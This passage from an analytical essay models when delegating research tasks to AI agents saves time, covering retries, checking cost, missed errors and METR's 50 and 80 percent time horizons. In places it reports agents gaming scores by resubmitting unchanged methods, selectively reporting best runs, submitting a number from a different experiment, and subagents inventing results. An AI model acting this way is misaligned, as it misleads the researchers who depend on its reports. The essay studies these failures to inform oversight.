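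His estimates apply to software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. He put the 50 percent horizon on such tasks between a month and several years for the models public on 1 March 2026. He thought this horizon was around 20 times longer than the one on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be only four times longer. By the end of 2026 he expected a 50 percent horizon of years to decades, but a 90 percent horizon of only hours or days. These are one researcher's tentative judgements, based on his own trials and on demonstrations by others.

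If an agent had a random 50 percent chance of failing each attempt at these tasks, four attempts against a reliable test would succeed 94 percent of the time, and the two horizons would be close together. Greenblatt expects them to be very far apart, even though checking takes little effort. His footnote explains that a 50 percent success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks rather than random failures on a given task, which fits the evidence from METR's repeated runs.

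One reply to Greenblatt questioned whether these tasks are really long, since many of them are easy to divide. To copy an existing program, someone can pick a single failing test, see how the original behaves, write the missing piece, and run all the tests again. A large team could finish the copy this way even if each person worked for only a few days and knew little about the whole project. The team would also make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover, which is roughly how the agents fail. If the horizon is measured by how long each person would need, it might be a few days or a week instead of months or years. Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely, but thought that even an agent with a short horizon by this measure could speed up AI research a lot.

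Dividing a job into steps also means that much less work is lost when the agent fails. An agent that gets each step right nine times in ten completes a 20-step job without a mistake only 12 percent of the time. If each step is tested and retried until it passes, and failures at a step are independent, the agent finishes after an average of about 22 attempts at single steps. The researcher doesn't have to look at any of the failed attempts.

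Greenblatt thinks little machine learning research currently fits this description. The tasks that do include writing a faster version of an experiment from an exact specification, building simple internal tools, and testing different prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most other research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments to verify it or judgement to choose the idea and interpret the result. When he gave his agents a difficult machine learning problem that was easy to check, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

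### A research problem with automatic scores

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner of Anthropic and UC Berkeley, 2026) describes a research problem built around automatic scoring. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that make small language models less prone to a known fault, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The study covered ten faults, with three to five benchmarks for each.

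In each attempt, an agent proposes a method, writes it up and trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). A separate program then scores the trained model and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly declined. Five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours and can see one another's methods and scores. They produce roughly 150 scored methods for each fault, and only one of them has to be good.

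For all ten faults, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the researchers couldn't see a score and revise their ideas. The result is better evidence for the value of many scored attempts than for the quality of any one attempt.

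Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning method is. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. This was one common form of cheating in the 1,601 attempts that Chen and colleagues monitored, and they excluded the 2.4 percent of attempts that involved cheating. The unseen benchmark guards against this kind of luck, as does a separate test in which another program holds adversarial conversations with the trained model. When agents optimized for just one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others.

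People still had to choose and validate the benchmarks before any of this could start. That work would count as part of the time spent checking, spread over all the attempts that use the benchmarks.

### The computing bill

Retries save human time by using more computing. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p runs on average: 1.1 at a success rate of 90 percent, 2 at 50 percent and 10 at 10 percent. A success takes more runs when the agent keeps failing on the same tasks. In the example with thirds and up to four attempts, the agent makes 2.3 runs per task on average and solves 65 percent of the tasks, so each success takes about 3.5 runs, compared with 2 if attempts were independent.

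Whether this matters depends on what a run costs. Chen and colleagues put the language model's cost at about $4 an hour per agent, and they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, as much as 6.4 hours of a researcher's time. That excludes the training runs, but 150 half-hour runs take only 75 GPU-hours.

Many experiments are much larger. If one attempt at an ablation occupies 100 GPUs for a day, an agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time uses an average of 24,000 GPU-hours per success, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time uses fewer than 2,700. A research group with a fixed supply of GPUs could therefore complete far fewer experiments with the less reliable agent, even if checking the results took no effort. The less reliable agent would also take longer to deliver a result, because it needs ten attempts on average,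 which take ten days if run one after another. Running the attempts in parallel avoids the wait but uses GPU time on some that an earlier success would have made unnecessary.

### Retrying until the checker says yes

So far the researcher or the program has caught every failure. If some failures get past the check, each retry is another chance for a wrong result to be accepted. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the check notices a failed attempt, and suppose the check never rejects a good result. With independent attempts, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

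(1 − p)(1 − d) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

At d = 0.9, the share of accepted results that are wrong is 9 percent for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 percent for one that succeeds 90 percent of the time. Allowing more attempts doesn't change this share, but it leads to more accepted results, so the number of wrong ones rises.

When failures repeat, the share of accepted results that are wrong also rises with more attempts, because the tasks the agent can't do use up the most attempts. On a task it never solves, the chance of accepting a wrong result within four attempts is 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴). In the example with thirds, allowing four attempts instead of one raises the share of tasks with an accepted result from 55 to 77 percent, but it also raises the share of accepted results that are wrong from 9 to 19 percent. For the 90 percent agent with the same pattern of failures, the share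 that are wrong rises from 1 to 3 percent. An unreliable agent with many retries is therefore a poor substitute for a reliable one when the check is imperfect, even if the human time looks similar.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) analyses a more general version of this process. One AI proposes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first AI uses the feedback to revise its answer. If no answer scores high enough within a set number of rounds, the task goes to a human expert. Cho and Sun prove that allowing more rounds never reduces the share of tasks that the AI completes without human review, but the error rate among those tasks can rise or fall. It might fall if the feedback improves later answers, or rise if later rounds mainly find answers that happen to score well.

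The scores alone don't show which of these is happening, so Cho and Sun have experts judge a sample of the accepted answers before anyone relies on the rest. They tested the method on questions about financial reports. As the experts judged more answers, the share of tasks that could skip review rose from 2.5 to 24.2 percent, while about 1.2 percent of released answers were wrong. The gain came from the extra judgements, not from extra attempts. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5 percent limit on errors or let at most 1.3 percent of tasks skip review.

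An expert can judge an answer about a company's accounts fairly quickly, but for some research there may be no expert who can do the same. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and that people and agents could miss the same systematic errors in them. Retrying until everyone is satisfied would then select results that look convincing, whether or not they are right.

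## The cost of checking research work, and errors that get through

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raises a model's accuracy from 79 to 84 percent. Before building on this result, a researcher would want to do most of the following:

- Read the code, to see whether the agent tested the method it describes and changed nothing else.
- Look for data leakage, where information from the test data has got into training and made the accuracy too high.
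- Look at the baseline, here the 79 percent. If the agent tuned the new method for a day and ran the old one with default settings, the comparison is unfair.
- Rerun both versions with different random seeds, which set chance elements such as the model's starting values. A gain of five points may be luck.
- Search the logs for selective reporting, meaning other runs that the agent tried and left out.

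Human researchers make these mistakes too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites earlier work that found leakage in seventeen scientific fields. Publishing the code doesn't reveal leakage or undisclosed tuning unless someone checks for them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study of selective reporting in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained after correcting for it.

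All this can take about as long as the research. People who evaluated the AI Scientist, an early system that writes whole papers, spent hours tracing code and logs to work out what it had really optimized. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) estimates that this takes about as much effort as the original research. The checking cost c is then close to 1, and delegating saves almost no time even if the agent never fails.

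### Wrong results that look right

When a training run crashes, the researcher sees an error message and loses little time. The agent also sees the message and can often fix the fault itself. The failures that reach the researcher are therefore more likely to look like successes. To find one, the researcher has to do most of the checks above on every result, including the correct ones.

CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which agents reproduce a published result from the paper's code and data. In one task, loading the data crashed because a file path was too long. Several agents worked out the cause, changed one setting and finished. On the same task, another agent couldn't find its data, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from a different experimental condition. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, used a language model to sort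 56 failures by cause. In 24 of them, the agent ran out of time or gave up, which anyone would notice. In 18, it used the wrong metric or computation.

An agent may also report a number that is in its files but belongs to a different result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied 135 papers that nine agents wrote as follow-ups to recent work, mostly in the physical sciences. An AI judge had passed only 21 of them on research integrity. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it, and overt cheating was rare. The group then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another run, metric or experiment. A program that only checks whether a reported number appears somewhere in the files accepts 87 to 95 percent of these.

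The newest agents did much better. One based on GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, though GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. A second judge, based on Claude Opus 5.5, ranked the companies in the same order on a sample of 30 papers but passed twice as many of the papers as the first judge did, so the pass rates are uncertain.

### Adding missed errors to the formula

The basic formula assumes that the researcher notices every failure. To drop that assumption, let d again be the detection rate, and let L be the cost of a missed error: all later human time lost to it, as a multiple of the time the task takes by hand. A failure then costs 1 if the researcher notices it and redoes the task, and L otherwise. The expected human time is:

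c + (1 − p)(d + (1 − d)L)

The speedup is 1 divided by the expected time, measured as a fraction of the time the task takes by hand. Suppose review takes 0.27 of the time by hand, as in GDPval, reviewers notice 80 percent of failures, and a missed error adds five times as long as the task takes by hand. Each failure then adds 0.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 on average, instead of the 1 it would add if reviewers noticed every failure. At a 50 percent success rate, the expected time is 0.27 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.17, so delegating is slower than working by hand, with a speedup of 0.85. At 90 percent, it is 0.27 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.45, a speedup of 2.2.

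These figures are calculated using values of d and L assumed for illustration. The table adds a case in which a missed error wastes 20 times as much time as the task takes.

| Success rate | Every failure noticed | d = 0.8, L = 5 | d = 0.8, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Missed errors support the claim that an agent with a 50 percent success rate saves little. With L = 5, the break-even success rate rises from 27 to 59 percent. A researcher with a fixed list of tasks would then save nothing with an agent that succeeds 50 percent of the time, because it would be better not to use it. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would save 55 percent of the time the work takes by hand. With L = 20, the break-even success rate is about 85 percent.

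L depends on what people do with the result. A wrong ablation in an appendix that nobody uses might waste no further time. If a group chooses its next month of experiments because of a four-hour ablation, an error could waste 40 times as much time as the task takes. With c and d as above, delegating to the 50 percent agent saves time only if L is below 3.3, while delegating to the 90 percent agent can save time up to an L of about 32.

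The formula understates the speedup from agents because it assumes that work done by hand contains no errors. Suppose one in twenty of the researcher's own results has an unnoticed error that also wastes five times as much time as the task takes by hand. Working by hand then takes 1.25 times as long once those later losses are included, and the speedups rise from 0.85 to 0.98 and from 2.2 to 2.7, so the 50 percent agent would roughly break even.

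Lijo applies the same comparison, which counts only the errors a tool adds, to an experiment with management consultants. The experimenters had deliberately chosen a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a wrong answer led to less than about 47 minutes of lost time later, which is 1.25 times as long as the task took without AI.

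### Passing the tests and being usable

Even when a program scores the work, a person may have to finish it. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task, and METR ran the original developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. The agent's work passed 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 points.

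METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found that the project could not add any of them to its code without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, a third of the time the tasks took by hand, and an average of 42 minutes across all 15.

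The agent's success rate was zero by the stricter standard, but delegating could still save time. If repairs take 42 minutes and doing the whole task without the agent takes 78, delegating saves time whenever instructions and review together take less than 36 minutes. METR calls its repair estimates very rough, and they didn't come from the projects' developers. The two projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, which a script that runs one experiment wouldn't have to meet.

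METR had taken the tasks from a randomized trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI tools. Lijo reanalysed the trial's data and used the time spent on fixes after review as a rough measure of errors that developers missed before submitting their work. Developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on these fixes when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both METR studies tested early-2025 models, so their success rates and speeds are weak evidence about current agents. Current agents may still produce work that passes tests but isn't usable, since AI developers still train models on tasks that programs can score.

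### Two unpublished research questions

An open-ended research question has no tests that an answer must pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables have shifted away from the data it was built on. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and additional GPU credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions.

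The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented GPU machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned those ideas too early. One agent tried a handful of detection signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. A rerun of that question with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems.

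These failures were errors of judgement about which experiments would settle the question, and assessing them took an expert. Checking the numbers wouldn't have exposed them. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their papers. They did find five cases in which a subagent, a helper started by the main agent, had invented or misreported a result, but the main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers and caught all five.

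In-depth grading took the authors days per paper, compared with the months they had spent on their own versions, so c looks small. But they could review so well because they had already done the research. Someone who delegates a question to avoid months of work would need longer to reach the same verdict, or would miss more.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Both authors still found minor results in the agents' work that interested them.

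### A timed comparison on reproducing papers

Reproducing a published result is a much narrower task, and agents now do it well. Nadgir and colleagues tested agents on a corrected version of CORE-Bench. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, and the next four each solved 38. The corrections show that automatic checks can themselves be wrong. After scores stopped rising, the group read the agents' logs and found 15 errors in the original 45 tasks, including wrong reference answers and tasks that nobody could solve. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an existing file from which the agent could copy the answer. Earlier agents hadn't got far enough to encounter most of these problems.

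The group ran a small randomized experiment to find out whether such agents save people time. Five of the study's authors reproduced results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each attempted ten papers, five by hand and five with an agent based on GPT-5.4, with a three-hour limit per session. Sessions by hand lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with an agent. The true factor is probably higher, because five of the 25 sessions by hand reached the time limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work without help.

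A factor of 2.11 means that a session with an agent took 0.47 times as long as the same work by hand. This includes time when the agent was working and the person could perhaps have done something else. It leaves out missed errors, because the group had no independently verified answers and didn't assess whether the reproductions were correct. If one in ten of the agent's results had an unnoticed error with L = 5, and the work by hand had none, the total would rise from 0.47 to 0.97, and nearly all the saving would disappear. The participants had also helped design the study, so they knew what it was about.

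### When reviewers have more to check

The formula treats d as fixed, but a reviewer with twice as much to read will probably notice less. Evidence on this comes from software companies, where developers submit each code change as a pull request for colleagues to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year.

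Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
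| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than others of the same size by the same developer, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. The 20 percent is a difference in elapsed time, which may be mostly waiting, so it can't be used to estimate c.

He and colleagues found no sign that more errors were getting through. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but note that these measures miss many defects. Such measures would miss even more in research, because a false experimental result can sit in a paper for years without breaking anything, whereas faulty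 software often breaks something people use.

Developers interviewed or surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI-assisted work leads to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing were no less likely to have trouble keeping up.

Misplaced trust can lower d as well. In part of Lijo's experiment, 30 percent of the financial summaries contained an error, but the AI reviewer's instructions put the rate at 3 percent. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the 40. When its instructions gave the true rate, it let none through. Based on the times given in those instructions, the misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per summary but lost 135 minutes later. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference.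 People may not behave like this reviewer, but a researcher who has seen an agent succeed on easy tasks could trust it too much on harder ones.

### Reviewing only the doubtful results

If an agent could identify which of its results were wrong, a person could review only those. In this example, an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks. Writing instructions takes 0.05 of the time needed to do a task by hand, and reviewing a result takes 0.22, so c is again 0.27 if a person reviews everything. As before, d is 0.8 and L is 5, and an error in an unreviewed result adds the full 5.

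| Results reviewed | Wrong results among them | Human time per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 10, flagged perfectly | 10 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| 20, flagged fairly well | 8 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| 20, chosen at random | 2 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| None | 0 | 0.55 | 1.8 |

With perfect flags, the researcher knows that every flagged result is wrong, so no wrong result gets through. Perfect flags more than double the speedup without changing the success rate, and fairly good flags increase the speedup by about a third. Relying on flags that are no better than chance is worse than reviewing everything. Reviewing a selection of 20 results beats a full review only if the selection includes at least five of the ten wrong ones.

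Current agents' confidence ratings don't reach that standard. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were after each CORE-Bench task. The agents succeeded 93 percent of the time but gave an average confidence of 32.1 percent. A researcher could correct for ratings that are too low, but not for the fact that each agent's ratings were no better than chance at separating its correct results from its wrong ones. The ratings fell as more commands failed during a task, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the final answer was right. Agents can also be overconfident. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites one that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none passed verification.

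Separate AI reviewers may do better than self-ratings. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. It was milder than the experts, though, and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers they rejected outright. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether this reviewer would have recognized a good one. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

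Simple programs can already do a small part of the checking. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built one that compares the words around each number in a paper with the labels in the agent's result files. It certifies a number only if the labels match and nearby false values would not have matched as well. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications (92 percent). But it certifies only about a quarter of the numbers, so a person still has to trace the rest, most of which are also correct. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the correct numbers, but also about three times as many misattributed ones. Neither method checks whether the experiment was sound, so a number inflated by data leakage would pass if the agent reported it faithfully.

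How agents keep their records also affects how well such checks work. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from each of three research agents, altered half of them to exaggerate the results, and had other agents look for the false ones. The auditing agents were less accurate when the evidence was scattered across separate experiments than when one record linked each claim to its source. Asking an agent to keep such a record may therefore raise d with less effort than asking it how confident it is.

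## Measuring agents at 50 or 80 percent success

The same agent can have a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50 percent success and less than half an hour at 80 percent, so the choice of rate strongly affects which research tasks seem ready to delegate. Neither rate is based on the success rate at which delegation breaks even, which ranged from 5 to 85 percent in the examples above.

### How METR calculates a horizon

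*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that take a person from about a second to 30 hours. For example, picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times skilled people took to complete it. It uses this mean because one very slow person affects it less than an ordinary average, as METR researcher David Rein explained in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Failed human attempts don't count. Rein would like to include them, because a failure suggests that a task is hard, but METR would need more people per task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29 percent of the 228 tasks in the current suite have no usable human time, so METR relies on an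 expert's estimate for those.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve describes how the probability of success S falls as the task length t increases:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, since S is 1/2 when t = h, and b sets how steeply success falls with length. METR chooses h and b separately for each agent so that the curve matches its passes and failures as closely as possible. To find the 80 percent horizon, set S(t) to 0.8. Then 1 + (t/h)^b = 1.25, so (t/h)^b = 1/4, and

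80 percent horizon = h × 4^(−1/b)

If b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. If b is 0.6, the curve is flatter and the 80 percent horizon is only a tenth of the 50 percent horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50 percent horizons. The table adds later agents. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Claude Opus 4.6, the statistician Alex Barry gives the 50 percent horizon in a March 2026 research note for METR, and his corrected estimates imply the 80 percent horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives only a lower bound for the 50 percent horizon, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80 percent horizon at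 4 hours.

| Agent | METR's task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | older | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | older | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | older | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | newer | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 | about 0.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | newer | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least 4 | at most 1 |

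The same agent's measured horizon differs between the two suites. When METR (2026) changed suites, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose by 55 percent, while the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent.

A researcher also has to convert the human times before applying them to a familiar project. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on a small set of METR's own coding tasks as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times. On that evidence, a "two-hour" task might take someone who knows the project between 7 and 24 minutes.

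### The case for 50 percent

A horizon at 50 percent success is less sensitive to faulty tasks than one at 80 percent. Suppose 5 percent of tasks at every length are broken, so that no agent can pass them, and the other tasks follow Claude Opus 4.5's curve. Horizons read from the lowered success rates would be 16 percent too short at 50 percent success and 39 percent too short at 80 percent. Above 95 percent, there would be no horizon. Other errors in the success rate also distort the 50 percent horizon less, because the curve is steepest there when plotted against the logarithm of task length.

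The estimate at 50 percent is still rough. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for agents at the end of 2025, so one or two more successes could noticeably change an agent's horizon. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

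The 50 percent horizon is also less certain for an agent that can do most of the suite. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and when Barry left them out, Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine learning engineering tasks on which the agent did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. Barry's corrected figures imply that the 80 percent horizon fell by only about a quarter.

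Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon, because an unusually hard selection of tasks lowers the estimates for all agents together. They found that the 50 percent horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, and the 80 percent horizon every 204 days. METR's newer estimate is 131 days per doubling since 2023. If both horizons keep growing at that rate, the 80 percent horizon would take about ten months to reach the present 50 percent horizon from a fivefold gap, and about 14 months from a tenfold gap.

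The close match between 207 and 204 days is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 80 percent horizon is h multiplied by a number that depends only on b. The two trends can therefore differ only if b drifts over time. The steepness of agents' curves showed no clear drift up to early 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5 had a much flatter curve than GPT-5. Its 50 percent horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80 percent horizon was only two minutes longer.

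### The case for 80 percent

Thomas Kwa, who co-led the original study, warned in a later note for METR that a 50 percent horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. He thinks some tasks are so hard to verify, or depend so much on reliability, that automating them isn't worthwhile below a 98 percent success rate.

A researcher can use the speedup formula to choose the threshold, by delegating tasks up to the length at which the agent's success rate falls to the break-even rate. The next table applies this to Claude Opus 4.5's curve. It assumes that checking takes 0.27 times as long as doing the task by hand, and it uses the earlier values for the detection rate d and the loss L from a missed error.

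| Missed errors | Break-even success rate | Longest task worth delegating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | about 26 hours |
| d = 0.8, L = 5 | 59% | about 2.5 hours |
| d = 0.8, L = 20 | 85% | about 15 minutes |

These lengths are in METR's units and apply only if the researcher's tasks resemble METR's. The 26-hour figure is extrapolated to about the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite. The 80 percent horizon, 27 minutes for this agent, is the better guide when a missed error would do serious harm, but it is far too strict when reviewers catch every failure. In that case, delegating a task at the 50 percent horizon would save 66 minutes on average, compared with only 14 minutes at the 80 percent horizon, because the longer task has much more time to save.

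In the AXRP interview, Rein said that METR doesn't really know which horizon would allow delegation on a large scale. He suggested 40 hours as a rough point at which people might hand over weeks of work, but he had become less confident in such thresholds after AI tools slowed developers down in METR's trial.

Marcus sees another reason to look at 80 percent success, because METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at that level, and more at 95 percent. Some commentators had concluded that nobody could measure AI progress any longer after Claude Mythos Preview went beyond what the tasks could measure at 50 percent. METR treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, and an 80 percent horizon of about four hours is well below that limit.

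METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds harder tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some would take people far longer and others are more open-ended. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. An agent that never succeeds at a kind of task scores zero whichever threshold METR uses.

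Requiring a higher success rate also doesn't make the tasks more realistic. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that progress looks much more modest at 80 percent, but thinks people risk reading too much into those figures too. He objects that many of the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

### Why the 80 percent horizon is not a separate measurement

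Kwa describes the 80 percent horizon as something of an afterthought, which METR added to check the main result. METR describes the whole curve with only two numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom separately. If an agent improves on long tasks that it rarely solves, the fitted curve can flatten, which lowers the 80 percent horizon even though the agent does no worse on short tasks.

The opposite can happen too. Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The altered agent is at least as good on every task, so the fall comes entirely from the curve fitting. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so it fits poorly when there are even a few failures. The failures in the original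 results therefore flattened the fitted curve, which pushed the two horizons apart.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because METR places some tasks at the wrong length, which blurs the relationship between length and success. Barry estimates that 80 percent of single human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of four. His rough correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises its 80 percent horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes, which reduces the ratio between them from about 10 to 6. The correction is very uncertain. When he added similar amounts of error to the data, the 50 percent horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled.

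Barry also tried other reasonable curves. Across these curves, Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80 percent horizon by a factor of 2. A logistic with the same b for every agent best predicted results on tasks it hadn't been fitted to. Nguyen and Fithian independently confirmed this, finding that the version with a shared b beat METR's own on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

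If the slope b is the same for all agents, their 80 percent horizons are the same fraction of their 50 percent horizons. Barry's figures imply a fraction of about one fifth. The 80 percent horizon then can't show that one agent is more reliable than another with the same 50 percent horizon. Agents may still have different slopes, but METR has too few tasks to estimate each one without adding more noise than information. The apparent lack of progress at 80 percent between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore be mostly noise.

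Nguyen and Fithian also dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that longer tasks are harder for AI up to about 2 minutes and again beyond 30 minutes, but barely in between. Where success hardly depends on length, a small error in the success rate changes the estimated horizon a lot. The 80 percent horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are all between 20 and 27 minutes, within this range, so the differences among them mean very little. Newer agents' 80 percent horizons are above it.

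### Why METR has no 99 percent horizon

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than METR's whole suite contains. An agent with a true success rate of 99 percent would fail about three of 300 tasks. On 30 tasks, it would have a 74 percent chance of failing none and so getting the same score as a perfect agent. The tasks must be diverse because a narrow set could leave out the kind of task the agent fails in practice.

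Measuring a 99 percent horizon would require almost perfect scoring, with far fewer than 1 percent of tasks broken, unfair or wrongly marked. If 2 percent were faulty, even a perfect agent would score 98 percent, and METR would estimate every agent's 99 percent horizon as zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to the 50 and 80 percent horizons. That may be right, but the evidence is two readings from one curve. Kwa and colleagues didn't think their data could support a confident estimate even at 95 percent.

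### Moss's reanalysis

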